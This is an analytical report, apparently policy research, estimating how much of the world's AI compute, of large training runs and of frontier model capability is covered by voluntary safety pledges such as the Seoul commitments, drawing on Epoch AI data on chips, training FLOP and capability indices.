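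The maker's specification is only a rough guide to a chip's performance. Epoch AI cautions that chips also differ in memory, data-transfer speed and software quality, and that the conversion suits training better than inference. On an index Epoch AI designed for inference by AI agents, world capacity grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, compared with only 2.6-fold in peak 8-bit speed, according to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a report from the Russian technology site iXBT. Nvidia's Blackwell chips supplied about 73 per cent of capacity on the inference index and 50 per cent on peak speed.

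Measuring inference capacity instead would therefore probably give more weight to a developer with many Blackwells, such as OpenAI, and less to Anthropic, which relies heavily on Trainium2. However, the inference index can overstate a chip's speed. A Blackwell chip running the Kimi K3 model reached only about half the speed that the index implied. Estimates for individual developers exist only in H100e.

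### Who owns the chips

Nvidia doesn't publish how much each customer buys, but it tells investors that roughly half of its data-centre revenue comes from the hyperscalers, the companies with the largest fleets of data centres. Epoch AI divides that half among them using analysts' estimates, then compares the result with each company's capital spending. Analysts had put Meta at about 11 per cent of Nvidia's data-centre revenue. If that figure had stayed constant, Nvidia's share of Meta's capital spending would have shrunk in 2025, which is hard to believe because Meta was spending heavily on AI that year, so Epoch AI raised its estimate to about 13 per cent. It assigns Google and Amazon all the chips they design themselves, and assigns all of Huawei's chips to Chinese customers as a group.

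On this method, Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Google had about a quarter of the world total. An earlier Epoch AI summary put the five companies' share at about two-thirds. The difference probably reflects an error recorded in Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026). In April, the researchers found that they had counted Oracle's Nvidia chips twice, which inflated the world total by about a million H100e, or 5 per cent.

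That correction also puts Oracle's Nvidia fleet at 5 per cent of the world's AI compute. Oracle did not sign the Seoul commitments, so subtracting its share from the 71 per cent leaves about 66 per cent for the four hyperscalers that did. (Counting Oracle's AMD chips might lower this by up to a point.) SpaceX, which bought xAI, adds nearly 3 per cent. Owners counted as committed under Seoul therefore held about 69 per cent of the world's AI compute. The published-policy count gives the same figure, because all five owners have published a policy.

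Chinese companies together owned just over 5 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, less than any one of the four largest American owners, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Chip Briefing's *Weekly*, a newsletter quoting the New York Times, puts their capacity at about 1.16 million H100e at the end of 2025, or nearly 6 per cent of a world total of 20 million. Epoch AI's dataset doesn't divide the Chinese total among companies, so it doesn't show how much Alibaba or DeepSeek has.

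### Why owning chips is not coverage

The 69 per cent figure counts chips by owner. A pledge applies to its signatory's own models, so models that another company runs on chips rented from Microsoft are covered only if that company has made its own pledge. Most leading developers rent their chips. OpenAI and Anthropic own almost none of the compute they use, and the ownership data list it under the cloud companies that supply it.

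Ownership data can understate or overstate coverage. Oracle signed nothing at Seoul, so its campus in Abilene, Texas, which had about 250,000 H100e by September 2025, would fall outside the pledges, even though it serves OpenAI, a signatory. SpaceX has agreed to rent capacity to Reflection AI, a start-up absent from the Seoul list, for $150 million a month, and ownership data would count those chips as covered. Because some errors raise the share and others lower it, 69 per cent can't be treated as an upper or lower limit on coverage.

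The ownership share would still be useful if governments wanted cloud companies to refuse service to developers without safety policies. Governments would have to ask the owners, and four companies hold two-thirds of the supply. None of the pledges in this report's three counts includes a promise to refuse service on these grounds.

### How much the five largest developers use

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives capacity at the end of 2025 for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs (Meta's AI division) and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). "Use" here means capacity available for research, training or inference, even if some chips were idle. The last column is each median divided by 16 million H100e, the middle estimate of the world's working AI compute.

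| Developer | Median, December 2025 (H100e) | 90% interval (H100e) | Share of 16 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | 10.9% |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | 9.9% |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | 7.4% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | 6.2% |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | 3.8% |
| **Sum of medians** | **6,127,000** | | **38.3%** |

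The intervals differ in width because the evidence behind them differs. OpenAI disclosed that it had 1.9 gigawatts of data-centre power at the end of 2025. To convert this into chips, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) assumes that OpenAI's chips matched the mix Nvidia was selling and uses the power each type draws. This gives 1.74 million H100e. A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported spending on cloud services gives a similar figure of 1.64 million.

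The figure for Anthropic comes from an OpenAI memo to investors, which put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts. OpenAI has a motive to understate a competitor's capacity, so the model allows a range of 1.0 to 1.9 gigawatts. The estimate fits the known size of Project Rainier, an Amazon campus in Indiana that had Trainium2 chips equivalent to about 470,000 H100s for Anthropic at the time.

For Google DeepMind, most of the uncertainty is about how Google divides its own fleet. Google owned about 4.98 million H100e, of which perhaps 69 per cent was up and running. Its finance chief has said that about half of the company's machine-learning compute goes to Google Cloud. Epoch AI assumes that DeepMind's models take 35 per cent of the cloud half and 57 per cent of the other half, or 46 per cent overall:

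4.98 million × 0.69 × 0.46 ≈ 1.58 million H100e

The 35 and the 57 are informed guesses. Meta's estimate has the same structure and depends on an equally uncertain assumption, described in the documentation as "vibe-sy", of a roughly 50:50 split between the AI division and the systems that choose posts and advertisements. SpaceXAI is the easiest to estimate because most of its chips were in two data centres in Memphis whose size is fairly well known. The median in the documentation is 635,000, not 615,000, because it allows for a chance that part of a new cluster was already running. The difference changes the five-company share by about a tenth of a percentage point.

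### Chips that have been sold but not installed

By the end of 2025, chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100e, but many of those chips were not yet running. Nvidia records a sale when it delivers to its immediate customer, often a firm that assembles servers, and the servers must then reach a data centre with power and cooling ready. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, reported in May 2025 that installation took about three months, though by late 2025 it had cut this to weeks. Overheating racks held up many of Nvidia's Blackwell systems for months in early 2025.

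Nobody publishes the number of working chips, so Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) approximates it with the number sold some months earlier. About 12 million H100e had been sold by the end of June 2025 and about 16 million by the end of September. Dividing 6.127 million H100e by these totals gives shares of 51 and 38 per cent, compared with 31 per cent using sales through the end of December.

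Those three figures exaggerate the effect of the lag. DeepMind's and Meta's medians already assume a lag of about one quarter between Google and Meta buying chips and installing them. If installation took two quarters everywhere, Google and Meta would also have had fewer working chips, so both the numerator and the denominator would shrink. The last column shows a rough correction based on Epoch AI's published inputs. It changes only the medians for DeepMind and Meta.

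| Installation lag | World total (H100e) | Share from the published medians | Share with the same lag for Google and Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 million | 31% | 36% |
| One quarter | 16 million | 38% | 38% |
| Two quarters | 12 million | 51% | 47% |

A lag of one quarter is the most plausible of the three. A lag of zero is impossible, and CoreWeave's record suggests that two quarters was too long for late 2025. Uneven delays also point to a shorter lag, because when sales are growing quickly, a few chips that go straight into service add more to the working fleet than a uniform delay would imply. The best single estimate is 38 per cent.

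### Why the interval ends do not add up

The table of developers gives no interval for the sum. The low ends add up to 4.26 million H100e and the high ends to 8.79 million, or 27 to 55 per cent of 16 million. That range would be a correct 90 per cent interval only if all five errors moved together, so that whenever the estimate for OpenAI was too high, the other four were too high by a corresponding amount.

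Each developer's capacity has a 5 per cent chance of being below the low end of its interval. If the errors were independent, the chance of this happening for all five would be 0.05 to the fifth power, about 3 in 10 million. Usually some estimates would be too high and others too low, so the errors would partly cancel. Assuming independence, we can combine the intervals by squaring the distances from each median to the interval's ends, adding them, and taking the square root. This gives a total of about 5.2 to 7.5 million H100e, or 32 to 47 per cent.

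The errors aren't independent either. All the estimates except SpaceXAI's depend on the same assumptions about Nvidia's chips, so an error in those assumptions would move them in the same direction. Some other errors move estimates in opposite directions, because capacity that Google rents to Anthropic is unavailable to DeepMind. The correct interval probably lies between the narrow range and the wide one. Finding it would require modeling all five developers and the world total jointly, since Google's chips count toward both DeepMind's estimate and the total.

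Adding the medians is also inexact. The distributions for DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta have longer tails above the median than below it, so the median of the combined total is probably slightly more than 6.127 million, but this matters much less than the lag.

### What the rest of the compute does

If the total is 16 million H100e, nearly 10 million belong to none of the five. Epoch AI names the likely uses of this remainder but does not give a full breakdown.

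The computing capacity used for recommender systems, which rank posts, videos and advertisements, is the easiest to estimate. By the published median estimates, Meta had about 830,000 H100e in use outside its AI division, and Google had about 740,000 used for internal tasks outside DeepMind, such as advertising, translation and maps. Cloud customers account for much more capacity. They include smaller developers, companies that run open-weight models, and firms working on image generation, biology, robotics or self-driving cars. Tesla alone reported 120,000 H100e for training in September 2025.

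Some of the remainder belongs to committed developers whom the dataset leaves out. Microsoft and Amazon train their own large models, but outsiders can't estimate how much compute they use. OpenAI's figure also excludes the capacity Microsoft uses to sell OpenAI's models through its cloud. That capacity could equal as much as 25 per cent of OpenAI's fleet, which would raise the 38 per cent to about 41. Anthropic's figure already includes comparable capacity, because Anthropic pays for it.

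Whether the remainder belongs in the denominator depends on the question. Pledges about frontier models don't cover systems such as Instagram's video recommender, so counting recommender chips understates how far the pledges reach. Removing Meta's and Google's internal systems from the 16 million raises the share to about 42 per cent. Robotics and biology models are harder to classify, because some could carry risks of their own even though few pledges mention them.

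Including all computing capacity in the denominator is the better default, provided readers understand that 38 per cent coverage doesn't mean that uncommitted rivals of OpenAI control the other 62 per cent. Chips that rank advertisements this year can train a frontier model next year, and Meta shifted capacity towards its AI division during 2025. Including everything also avoids having to judge which workloads count as frontier AI, for which Epoch AI has no settled definition.

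### Coverage under the three counts

All five developers signed at Seoul and have published a policy, so the Seoul count and the published-policy count are the same. The figure is closer to a minimum than a best estimate because it includes nothing from Microsoft, Amazon, Mistral, Samsung or any other signatory.

The any-pledge count should include chips owned by Chinese signatories, but the data only give a total for all Chinese owners. The table adds that total, which assumes that every owner signed the Chinese commitments and used its chips for AI models that those commitments cover. This makes the count too high, because some Chinese developers, apparently including Moonshot, have not signed any commitments.

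| Count | Of 12 million H100e | Of 16 million | Of 20 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul | 51% | 38% | 31% |
| Published-policy | 51% | 38% | 31% |
| Any-pledge, with all legally acquired Chinese chips | 61% | 46% | 36% |
| Any-pledge, with smuggled chips as well | 66% | 50% | 40% |

Even on these generous assumptions, the any-pledge count adds only 5 to 10 points before accounting for smuggled chips, while the choice of lag changes the result by 20 points. Chip data are therefore a poor basis for deciding whether China's commitments should count, because so little of the world's measured compute is affected by the answer.

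The five-developer dataset also can't be used to identify an important uncommitted developer, because every developer in it is committed. It covers only American companies. Epoch AI says this reflects how far its research has progressed, and that leading Chinese laboratories would qualify in principle. Uncommitted developers appear only as part of a remainder that also includes the advertising systems.

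### Smuggled chips and capacity rented abroad

Smugglers evade US restrictions on exporting advanced chips to China. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that they had moved 660,000 H100e into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median estimate would be about a third of China's compute.

The researchers estimated the number of smuggled chips in two ways. First, they added up the chips alleged to have been smuggled in indictments and press investigations, which came to almost 300,000 H100e, and scaled up the total to account for undetected smuggling. The largest case is against employees of the server maker Supermicro, whom prosecutors accuse of diverting $2.5 billion of servers. Second, they multiplied the estimated number of black-market sellers in China by the number of chips each one sells. The first method gives about 530,000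 and the second about 700,000, and the published estimate is a weighted blend of the two. The interval is wide mainly because the detection rate could be anywhere from 10 to 80 per cent.

Smuggled chips don't add to the world total, because Nvidia had already recorded their sale, usually to a server company or a small cloud provider in Asia. A corrected dataset moves them from "other owners" to China. Adding the median estimate of smuggled chips raises China's share of ownership from nearly 6 per cent to about 9, and adding the top of the interval raises it to about 14. The Seoul and published-policy figures for use don't change, apart from any smuggled chips that Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI may have bought.

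Chinese companies can generally rent advanced American chips in data centres outside China without breaking US export rules, and ByteDance is a customer of Oracle's cloud. The ownership data list chips rented this way under the cloud company, and the usage data include them in the remainder. Epoch AI does not estimate how many there are, but each 500,000 H100e that signatories of the Chinese commitments rented abroad would add about 3 percentage points to any-pledge coverage, given a total of 16 million. If these rentals are large, the 5 per cent ownership share that people often cite as evidence that China lags far behind also understates what Chinese developers can do.

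### What has changed during 2026

At the end of November 2026, Epoch AI's published figure for the hyperscalers' share covered only the period up to the fourth quarter of 2025. Epoch AI has listed no revision to its usage estimates since it first released them on 3 September. All the shares above are therefore about a year old, and the stock of compute more than doubles each year.

More recent evidence suggests that the five developers' share has risen. Epoch AI expected OpenAI and Anthropic each to have about four times as much compute at the end of 2026 as a year earlier, and the world's stock to roughly triple. If both forecasts are right, the two companies' share of working compute will grow from 18 per cent to about 24 per cent. Coverage would rise by about 6 points if the other three developers kept their shares.

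Company accounts support the forecast for Anthropic. Josh You calculated in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, and that OpenAI's spending is tripling each year. Part of Anthropic's new capacity comes from SpaceX, which has rented it all of the Colossus 1 data centre, about 280,000 H100e. The deal moves compute from one committed developer to another, so it does not change coverage, and it would not appear in ownership data.

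The same accounts show that compute is a poor measure of public use. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reports that serving customers took at most 27 per cent of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026. Most of the rest went on training, research and the company's own use of Claude. OpenAI divided its compute about equally between research and inference in 2025. Token volumes therefore have to come from other sources.

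Ownership is harder to project. The five hyperscalers' capital spending reached $230 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 118 per cent in a year, according to Understanding AI's *19 charts that explain the state of AI* (2026). Spending on that scale would normally raise their share of the chips owned. But in the quarter to January 2026 Nvidia's sales to other customers grew faster than its sales to hyperscalers, whose share of its data-centre revenue slipped to just over half. Anthropic has also ordered $21 billion of Google's TPUs, which it will own outright, giving it a sizeable fleet, as xAI had before SpaceX bought it.

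## Training-run estimates: who trains the largest models

Estimates of individual training runs show how a developer used part of the computing capacity shown in chip data. Laws most often define a frontier model by the amount of computation used to train it, according to Third Way, an American think tank.

### How to estimate a training run

Developers of leading models rarely publish their training compute, so outsiders calculate it from other details. The simplest method in Epoch AI's *Estimation* needs only the model's size and the amount of text it was trained on:

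training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

To process one token, the computer does one multiplication and one addition per parameter. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations per parameter. Mixture-of-experts models send each token through only part of the network, so the formula uses only their active parameters.

The alternative is to start from the hardware:

training compute ≈ chips × seconds × peak speed × utilisation

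Utilisation is the fraction of peak speed that the chips achieve in practice. It is usually 30 to 50 per cent in large runs, because the chips spend much of their time waiting for data.

Both methods work for Llama 2 70B, an open-weight model that Meta released in July 2023. It has 70 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 2 trillion tokens:

6 × 70 billion × 2 trillion = 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP

Meta also reported that the run took 1,720,320 hours of work by Nvidia A100 chips, each with a peak speed of about 312 trillion operations a second. Epoch AI assumes 40 per cent utilisation:

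1,720,320 × 3,600 × 312 trillion × 0.40 ≈ 7.7 × 10^23 FLOP

The results differ by less than 10 per cent, and assuming a utilisation of 43.5 per cent would make them equal. By either estimate, training Llama 2 took about a twelfth of the 10^25 FLOP above which the EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk.

If a developer publishes neither set of inputs, Epoch AI infers training compute from test scores. For each test, it fits a curve relating score to compute for models whose compute it knows, then reads off the compute that matches the new model's score. The estimate is the median across tests.

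Epoch AI checked the method on models whose compute was known. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, enough to put a model on the wrong side of a legal threshold. Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B took 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP to train, but the estimate from its scores was 1.5 × 10^25. If Alibaba had kept its figures secret, the list of models above 10^25 FLOP would probably have wrongly included this uncommitted model. The estimate for DeepSeek-V2 was 4.6 times too high.

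### The 33 models above 10^25 FLOP

As of late November 2026, Epoch AI listed 33 publicly disclosed models that it believes took at least 10^25 FLOP to train. The newest date from spring 2025, so the list describes the field about eighteen months earlier. The table groups the models by developer. Its totals leave out eight models, four from OpenAI and four from Google, for which Epoch AI gives no figure.

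| Developer | Models | Summed FLOP (× 10^25) | Signed at Seoul? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 8 | 14.5 (4 models) | yes |
| Google | 6 | 6.6 (2 models) | yes |
| Anthropic | 5 | 28.6 | yes |
| xAI | 2 | 49.0 | yes |
| Meta | 2 | 9.0 | yes |
| Zhipu | 2 | 4.8 | yes |
| Mistral | 2 | 3.2 | yes |
| Inflection | 2 | 2.0 | yes |
| Nvidia | 1 | 1.8 | yes |
| ByteDance | 1 | 2.5 | no |
| Huawei | 1 | 1.1 | no |
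| Aramco | 1 | 1.1 | no |
| **Total** | **33** | **124.2** | **30 models** |

Seoul signatories trained 30 of the 33 models, or 91 per cent, and those models account for 96 per cent of the total training FLOP. The three exceptions are ByteDance's Doubao-pro, Huawei's Pangu Ultra and Metabrain, a model from the Saudi oil company Aramco. ByteDance and Huawei signed the Chinese commitments, so only Aramco has signed none of the pledges counted here.

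| Count | Models above 10^25 FLOP | Share of their summed FLOP | Models above 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul | 30 of 33 (91%) | 96% | 2 of 2 |
| Published-policy | 24 of 33 (73%) | 88% | 2 of 2 |
| Any-pledge | 32 of 33 (97%) | 99% | 2 of 2 |

The published-policy count is lower because Zhipu, Mistral and Inflection each have two models on the list but no policy on METR's list. Their models are fairly small, so weighting by FLOP closes more than half of the gap.

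The FLOP column is unreliable for comparing individual developers. xAI has 39 per cent of the total, almost all of it from one model, Grok-3. Yet at the end of 2025 xAI had the fewest chips of the five developers in Epoch AI's usage data. OpenAI had the most chips but has only 12 per cent of the FLOP total, largely because half its models have no FLOP figure.

The combined share of the Seoul signatories is much less sensitive to estimation errors, since errors that shift FLOP from one signatory to another do not affect it. The eight missing models all come from signatories, so adding them could only raise the share. Even if the estimates for all three models from non-signatories were three times too low, the share would still be 89 per cent.

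The share by number of models is less certain. Epoch AI lists another 22 models, including the Chinese video generators Kling and Seedance, that it believes are below 10^25 FLOP but that might be above it. If all 22 were above the threshold and came from uncommitted developers, the Seoul share would be 30 of 55 models, or 55 per cent. Even then, if each of the 22 used exactly 10^25 FLOP, the Seoul share of FLOP would still be 82 per cent.

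Epoch AI also searched some companies more thoroughly than others. It reviewed every recent release from seven developers known to have enough hardware, and six of them signed at Seoul. For other developers, it relied on brief checks, test leaderboards (including two that focus on Chinese models) and the most-downloaded models on Hugging Face. A large model that its developer never announced would not appear.

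Ten of the 33 models came out before the Seoul summit, so their developers could not have applied the commitments while training them. Signatories trained 20 of the remaining 23, or 87 per cent.

### What a higher or lower threshold does

California and New York both set their thresholds at 10^26 FLOP. Only two models on Epoch AI's list exceed that, Grok-3 at 4.6 × 10^26 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 at 1.5 × 10^26, so coverage is 100 per cent under all three counts. The Seoul share is already 100 per cent at any threshold above 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP, the compute used to train Doubao-pro, the largest uncommitted model. The published-policy share reaches 100 per cent at 4 × 10^25.

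Lowering the threshold raises the Chinese share of models. When Epoch AI counted models above 10^23 FLOP in 2024, it found 81, about a quarter of them Chinese. The Chinese share is 12 per cent on the 10^25 list and zero above 10^26. A higher threshold can therefore make voluntary pledges appear to cover a larger share of models, even with the same estimates.

The 100 per cent figure is based on very few models. Opus 4 may not belong among them, because Epoch AI's range for it is 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26 FLOP. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 probably does belong, although the list gives it only 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP. A later Epoch AI article suggests that pre-training it cost about $200 million. Training Grok 4, released in July 2025, cost about $500 million and took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, and at the same price per operation $200 million would buy about 2 × 10^26. These corrections change the number of models but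 not the coverage, because OpenAI and xAI are committed under every count.

A more serious problem is how many models are missing. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) gave a median projection of about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, with 10 in its conservative scenario and 80 in its aggressive one. If the median is right and outsiders can identify only three of the 30, true coverage could be anywhere from 10 to 100 per cent. The lower end is implausible, since American signatories own most of the chips such runs need. But published estimates are not enough to rule out that ByteDance or Alibaba has trained a model of that size.

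A fixed threshold also stops identifying frontier models after a while. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold each year since 2020, or tenfold in roughly seventeen months. GPT-4, the best model in the world in 2023, took 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train, which would be small for a leading company today. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will have passed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. By then the EU's threshold will include many models too far behind the leaders to fall under the Seoul commitments.

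### Estimates are getting harder to make

Epoch AI's main database gives training compute for only 1,429 of its 3,731 models, or 38 per cent. The gaps are most damaging for the largest models. An Epoch AI table gives no figure for GPT-5.2 Pro, which OpenAI released in December 2025. Epoch AI's 2026 summary still lists Grok 4 as the largest known training run, although it is more than a year old. No estimate appears to have been published for any closed frontier model released in 2026.

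Open-weight developers disclose more, but often not enough to estimate training compute. The newsletter China AI Dispatch reports that Meituan, a Chinese delivery company that did not sign at Seoul, trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese-made chips. If every parameter were active for every token, the model would pass 10^25 FLOP after 1.7 trillion tokens, fewer than Meta used to train Llama 2. If only 50 billion were active, it would need 33 trillion tokens. The parameter count alone is therefore not enough to determine whether Meituan belongs on the list.

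### Reinforcement learning and GPT-5

The formula also misses a growing part of training, because 6 × parameters × tokens describes only pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text. Post-training, which follows, now relies heavily on reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a problem many times and the developer adjusts its parameters to favour the attempts that succeeded. The amount of text the model produces in this process depends on the number of problems and attempts, which developers seldom disclose. Epoch AI does not infer compute from test scores for such models either, because the relationship between compute and scores may be different.

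Omitting post-training compute used to make little difference. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), most language models took about 100 times as much compute to pre-train as to post-train until new techniques arrived around September 2024. By one estimate in the article, developers could then increase post-training compute tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training compute would grow from 1 per cent of pre-training compute to the same amount in eight months, and the formula would omit half the total. That pace cannot last for much more than a year, because post-training would soon take up most of the compute budget.

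The new techniques also weakened the link between compute and capability. Epoch AI's rough estimate is that they let developers cut pre-training compute about tenfold without losing performance. OpenAI used them on a smaller model to make GPT-5, which probably took less compute than GPT-4.5 but beat it at coding and search. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* notes that GPT-4.5 had disappointed many people. A FLOP-weighted share therefore gives OpenAI more credit for GPT-4.5 than for GPT-5.

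Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to reverse this and use more compute than GPT-4.5. GPT-6 Astra began reaching customers in September 2026, but the list does not include it.

A single training run also doesn't show how much computing a developer uses to build models. OpenAI's spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, the year it released GPT-5, because experiments use so much of it. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* reached a similar conclusion using accounts from Zhipu and MiniMax. Chip data are the better source for estimating a developer's total effort.

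### Learning from another model

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. It can give a small model abilities that would otherwise have required a much larger training run, and the usual estimate of the small model's training compute leaves out nearly all the computing behind those abilities.

Suppose a developer trains a model the size of Llama 2 70B on 2 trillion tokens written by a stronger model. The training takes 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP. If the stronger model has 500 billion active parameters, writing the text takes two operations per parameter per token, or 2 × 10^24 FLOP. Together, these are under a third of the EU threshold. The total passes either threshold only if it includes the compute that trained the stronger model, perhaps 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI raises the question of whether to include that compute but doesn't answer it. DataHub's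 March 2026 copy of Epoch AI's database has separate fields for post-training compute and for the compute behind distillation or synthetic data, so researchers can record the figures if developers publish them.

Counting the stronger model's whole training run toward each model distilled from it would be excessive, since the same 5 × 10^26 FLOP could be counted a hundred times for a hundred small models. Leaving it out understates the capability of developers that follow the frontier. Committed companies distil their own models too, but distillation helps most when someone else has already paid to train the stronger model. FLOP-weighted coverage therefore probably overstates the committed developers' share of AI capability.

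A version of New York's bill covered models distilled from a frontier model if the distillation cost at least $5 million. California's definition, which the California Department of Technology quotes, counts the compute for the original run plus any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material change. Training a new model from scratch on another model's answers arguably doesn't change the other model, so that model's training compute would not count toward the new one's total.

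### What developers think should count

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, has proposed standards for these calculations. Its *Issue Brief* accepts the formula and the hardware method, and recommends counting all operations equally, whatever their numerical precision. It would allow approximations that change the total by less than 5 per cent. Post-training that used 1 per cent as much compute as pre-training would have fallen within that margin, but at 10 per cent it does not.

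The Forum would exclude recomputation and discarded branches. In recomputation, chips repeat earlier calculations because storing the results would take too much memory. Leaving it out makes sense because it adds nothing to the model's abilities, but anyone estimating compute from chip-hours has to correct for it. Discarded branches are versions that a developer trains and then abandons. Excluding them is reasonable for predicting what the final model can do, but less so for measuring how much frontier development a company does, because an abandoned model may be as dangerous as a released one while it exists, and thieves could still steal its weights.

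When several variants of one model exceed a threshold, the Forum proposes that the developer report only the best one, about every six months. Epoch AI similarly leaves out variants built on a model it has already counted. The brief does not mention the compute used to generate a distilled model's training text.

### Disclosures that would make the share computable

For each new model, an analyst would need its pre-training compute, its post-training compute, the model it was built on, and any other model that generated a substantial part of its training text. A compute range such as 1 to 3 × 10^26 FLOP would be precise enough, because tripling the compute estimates for uncommitted models lowers the Seoul share on Epoch AI's list by only seven percentage points.

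In *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, Belfield (2025) proposes that Seoul signatories also share a training run's expected compute, dates and cluster location before it starts. He argues that governments could check the figures against one another, since a run's length, compute and data should be in proportion. Companies may well invoke the Seoul text's exception for commercial secrets, because compute reveals much of what a model cost. Belfield responds that companies can give governments the details they withhold from the public.

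Full disclosure by every signatory would supply only the numerator of the signatories' share, not the total, because Alibaba, ByteDance and Meituan made no promise at Seoul. Belfield notes that the EU's AI Act requires providers to supply similar information. The Commission could therefore publish the number of models above 10^25 FLOP and the share that comes from signatories, without naming any company. These figures would leave out models that developers do not offer in Europe.

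## Test scores: how far the best models outside the pledges lag

Training compute has become a poor guide to what a model can do. GPT-5, for example, outperformed GPT-4.5 despite using less training compute. Tests measure ability more directly. A benchmark is a fixed set of problems, such as bugs to fix in real software or exam questions written by specialists, with a marking scheme. Each benchmark covers a narrow range of skills and can't rank the best models once they all solve nearly every problem. Two organisations therefore combine many benchmarks into a single number.

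### Two capability indices

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) uses scores from 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI. Most models have taken only some of them, so a simple average would be unfair. The index assumes that each model has one underlying level of ability, C, and that its expected score on a benchmark follows an S-shaped curve:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a × (C − d)))

Here d is the benchmark's difficulty and a is how sharply scores rise with ability. If d were 150 and a were 0.2, a model at 140 would score 12 per cent, one at 150 would score 50 per cent and one at 160 would score 88 per cent. Software finds the values of C, d and a that best fit all the results. Two models that were tested on different benchmarks can then be compared through other models that were tested on both benchmarks.

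Epoch AI fixed the scale by setting Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150. A model needs results on at least four benchmarks to get a score. Google DeepMind, a committed developer, funded the paper behind the method, and some of its researchers co-wrote it. Epoch AI, however, controls the index and publishes its code.

The other index, the Intelligence Index, comes from the testing company Artificial Analysis, which runs the tests itself. It is a weighted average of nine tests, in which office work, coding, science and general knowledge each carry a quarter of the weight. Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced version 5 on 27 October, with 60 per cent of the weight on tests whose questions or answers are private.

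The scores can measure a lag, the number of months between a committed developer reaching a level of ability and an uncommitted developer reaching it. Neither index can be turned into a share of the world's capability. The ECI can't because its zero point is arbitrary. The Intelligence Index has a firmer zero, because most of its parts are percentages of tasks solved, but its scores can't be added up, since two models that each solve the same half of the tasks together still solve only half.

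### The lag of open-weight models

Published estimates compare open-weight models with closed ones. In May 2026 Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI estimated that since January the best open-weight models had trailed the frontier by an average of four months, or 8 ECI points, about the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

For each day from 1 January to 28 May, the lag is the number of days since the most recent date on which the world's best model was not significantly better than that day's highest-scoring open-weight model.

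The length of the lag depends on how "significantly" is defined. ECI scores are uncertain, so the researchers recalculated the index many times from random resamples of the test results. They counted an open-weight model as caught up with an older leader if it scored higher in at least 5 per cent of those recalculations. Requiring a strictly higher score instead would lengthen the average lag to six months.

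A strict rule can give absurd results when scores are close. Zhipu's GLM-5.1 scored 149.94 in April 2026, so it would count as still behind GPT-5, which was eight months older and scored 150.00. But the 5 per cent rule is generous to the followers. According to Epoch AI, the ECI frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so the 8-point gap the rule permits is about seven months of progress. Four months is a sensible estimate of the lag for someone who wants to know how soon a dangerous ability might spread, but the typical lag is probably nearer six.

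Epoch AI's earlier estimate, from October 2025, was a lag of about three months, with a 90 per cent interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. It covered the period since January 2023 and averaged the lag over levels of ability instead of over days, so the rise from three months to four is weak evidence that the gap has widened. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published by the UK government's AI Security Institute in December 2025, used other organisations' data and estimated a lag of four to eight months.

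Open-weight models have sometimes caught up with closed ones. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, rated on a par with the best closed model until OpenAI's o1-mini appeared that September. Meta had signed the Seoul commitments two months before releasing Llama 3.1 405B, so this was one signatory catching up with others.

### From open and closed to committed and uncommitted

Some committed developers release open-weight models, including OpenAI, Google and Zhipu, which signed at Seoul and is one of the strongest open-weight developers. Alibaba, which is uncommitted under the Seoul and published-policy counts, offers several of its best Qwen models only through an API, without releasing their weights.

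The table recodes Edwards and Emberson's comparison using their published scores. For each period, it shows the best open-weight model and the best model from a developer outside each count. The last row gives the average daily gap, in ECI points, to the best model in the world, which always came from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

| Dates in 2026 | Open-weight | Outside Seoul count | Outside published-policy count | Outside any-pledge count |
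|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–26 January | DeepSeek-V3.2 (146.5) | DeepSeek-V3.2 | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Kimi K2 Thinking (145.6) |
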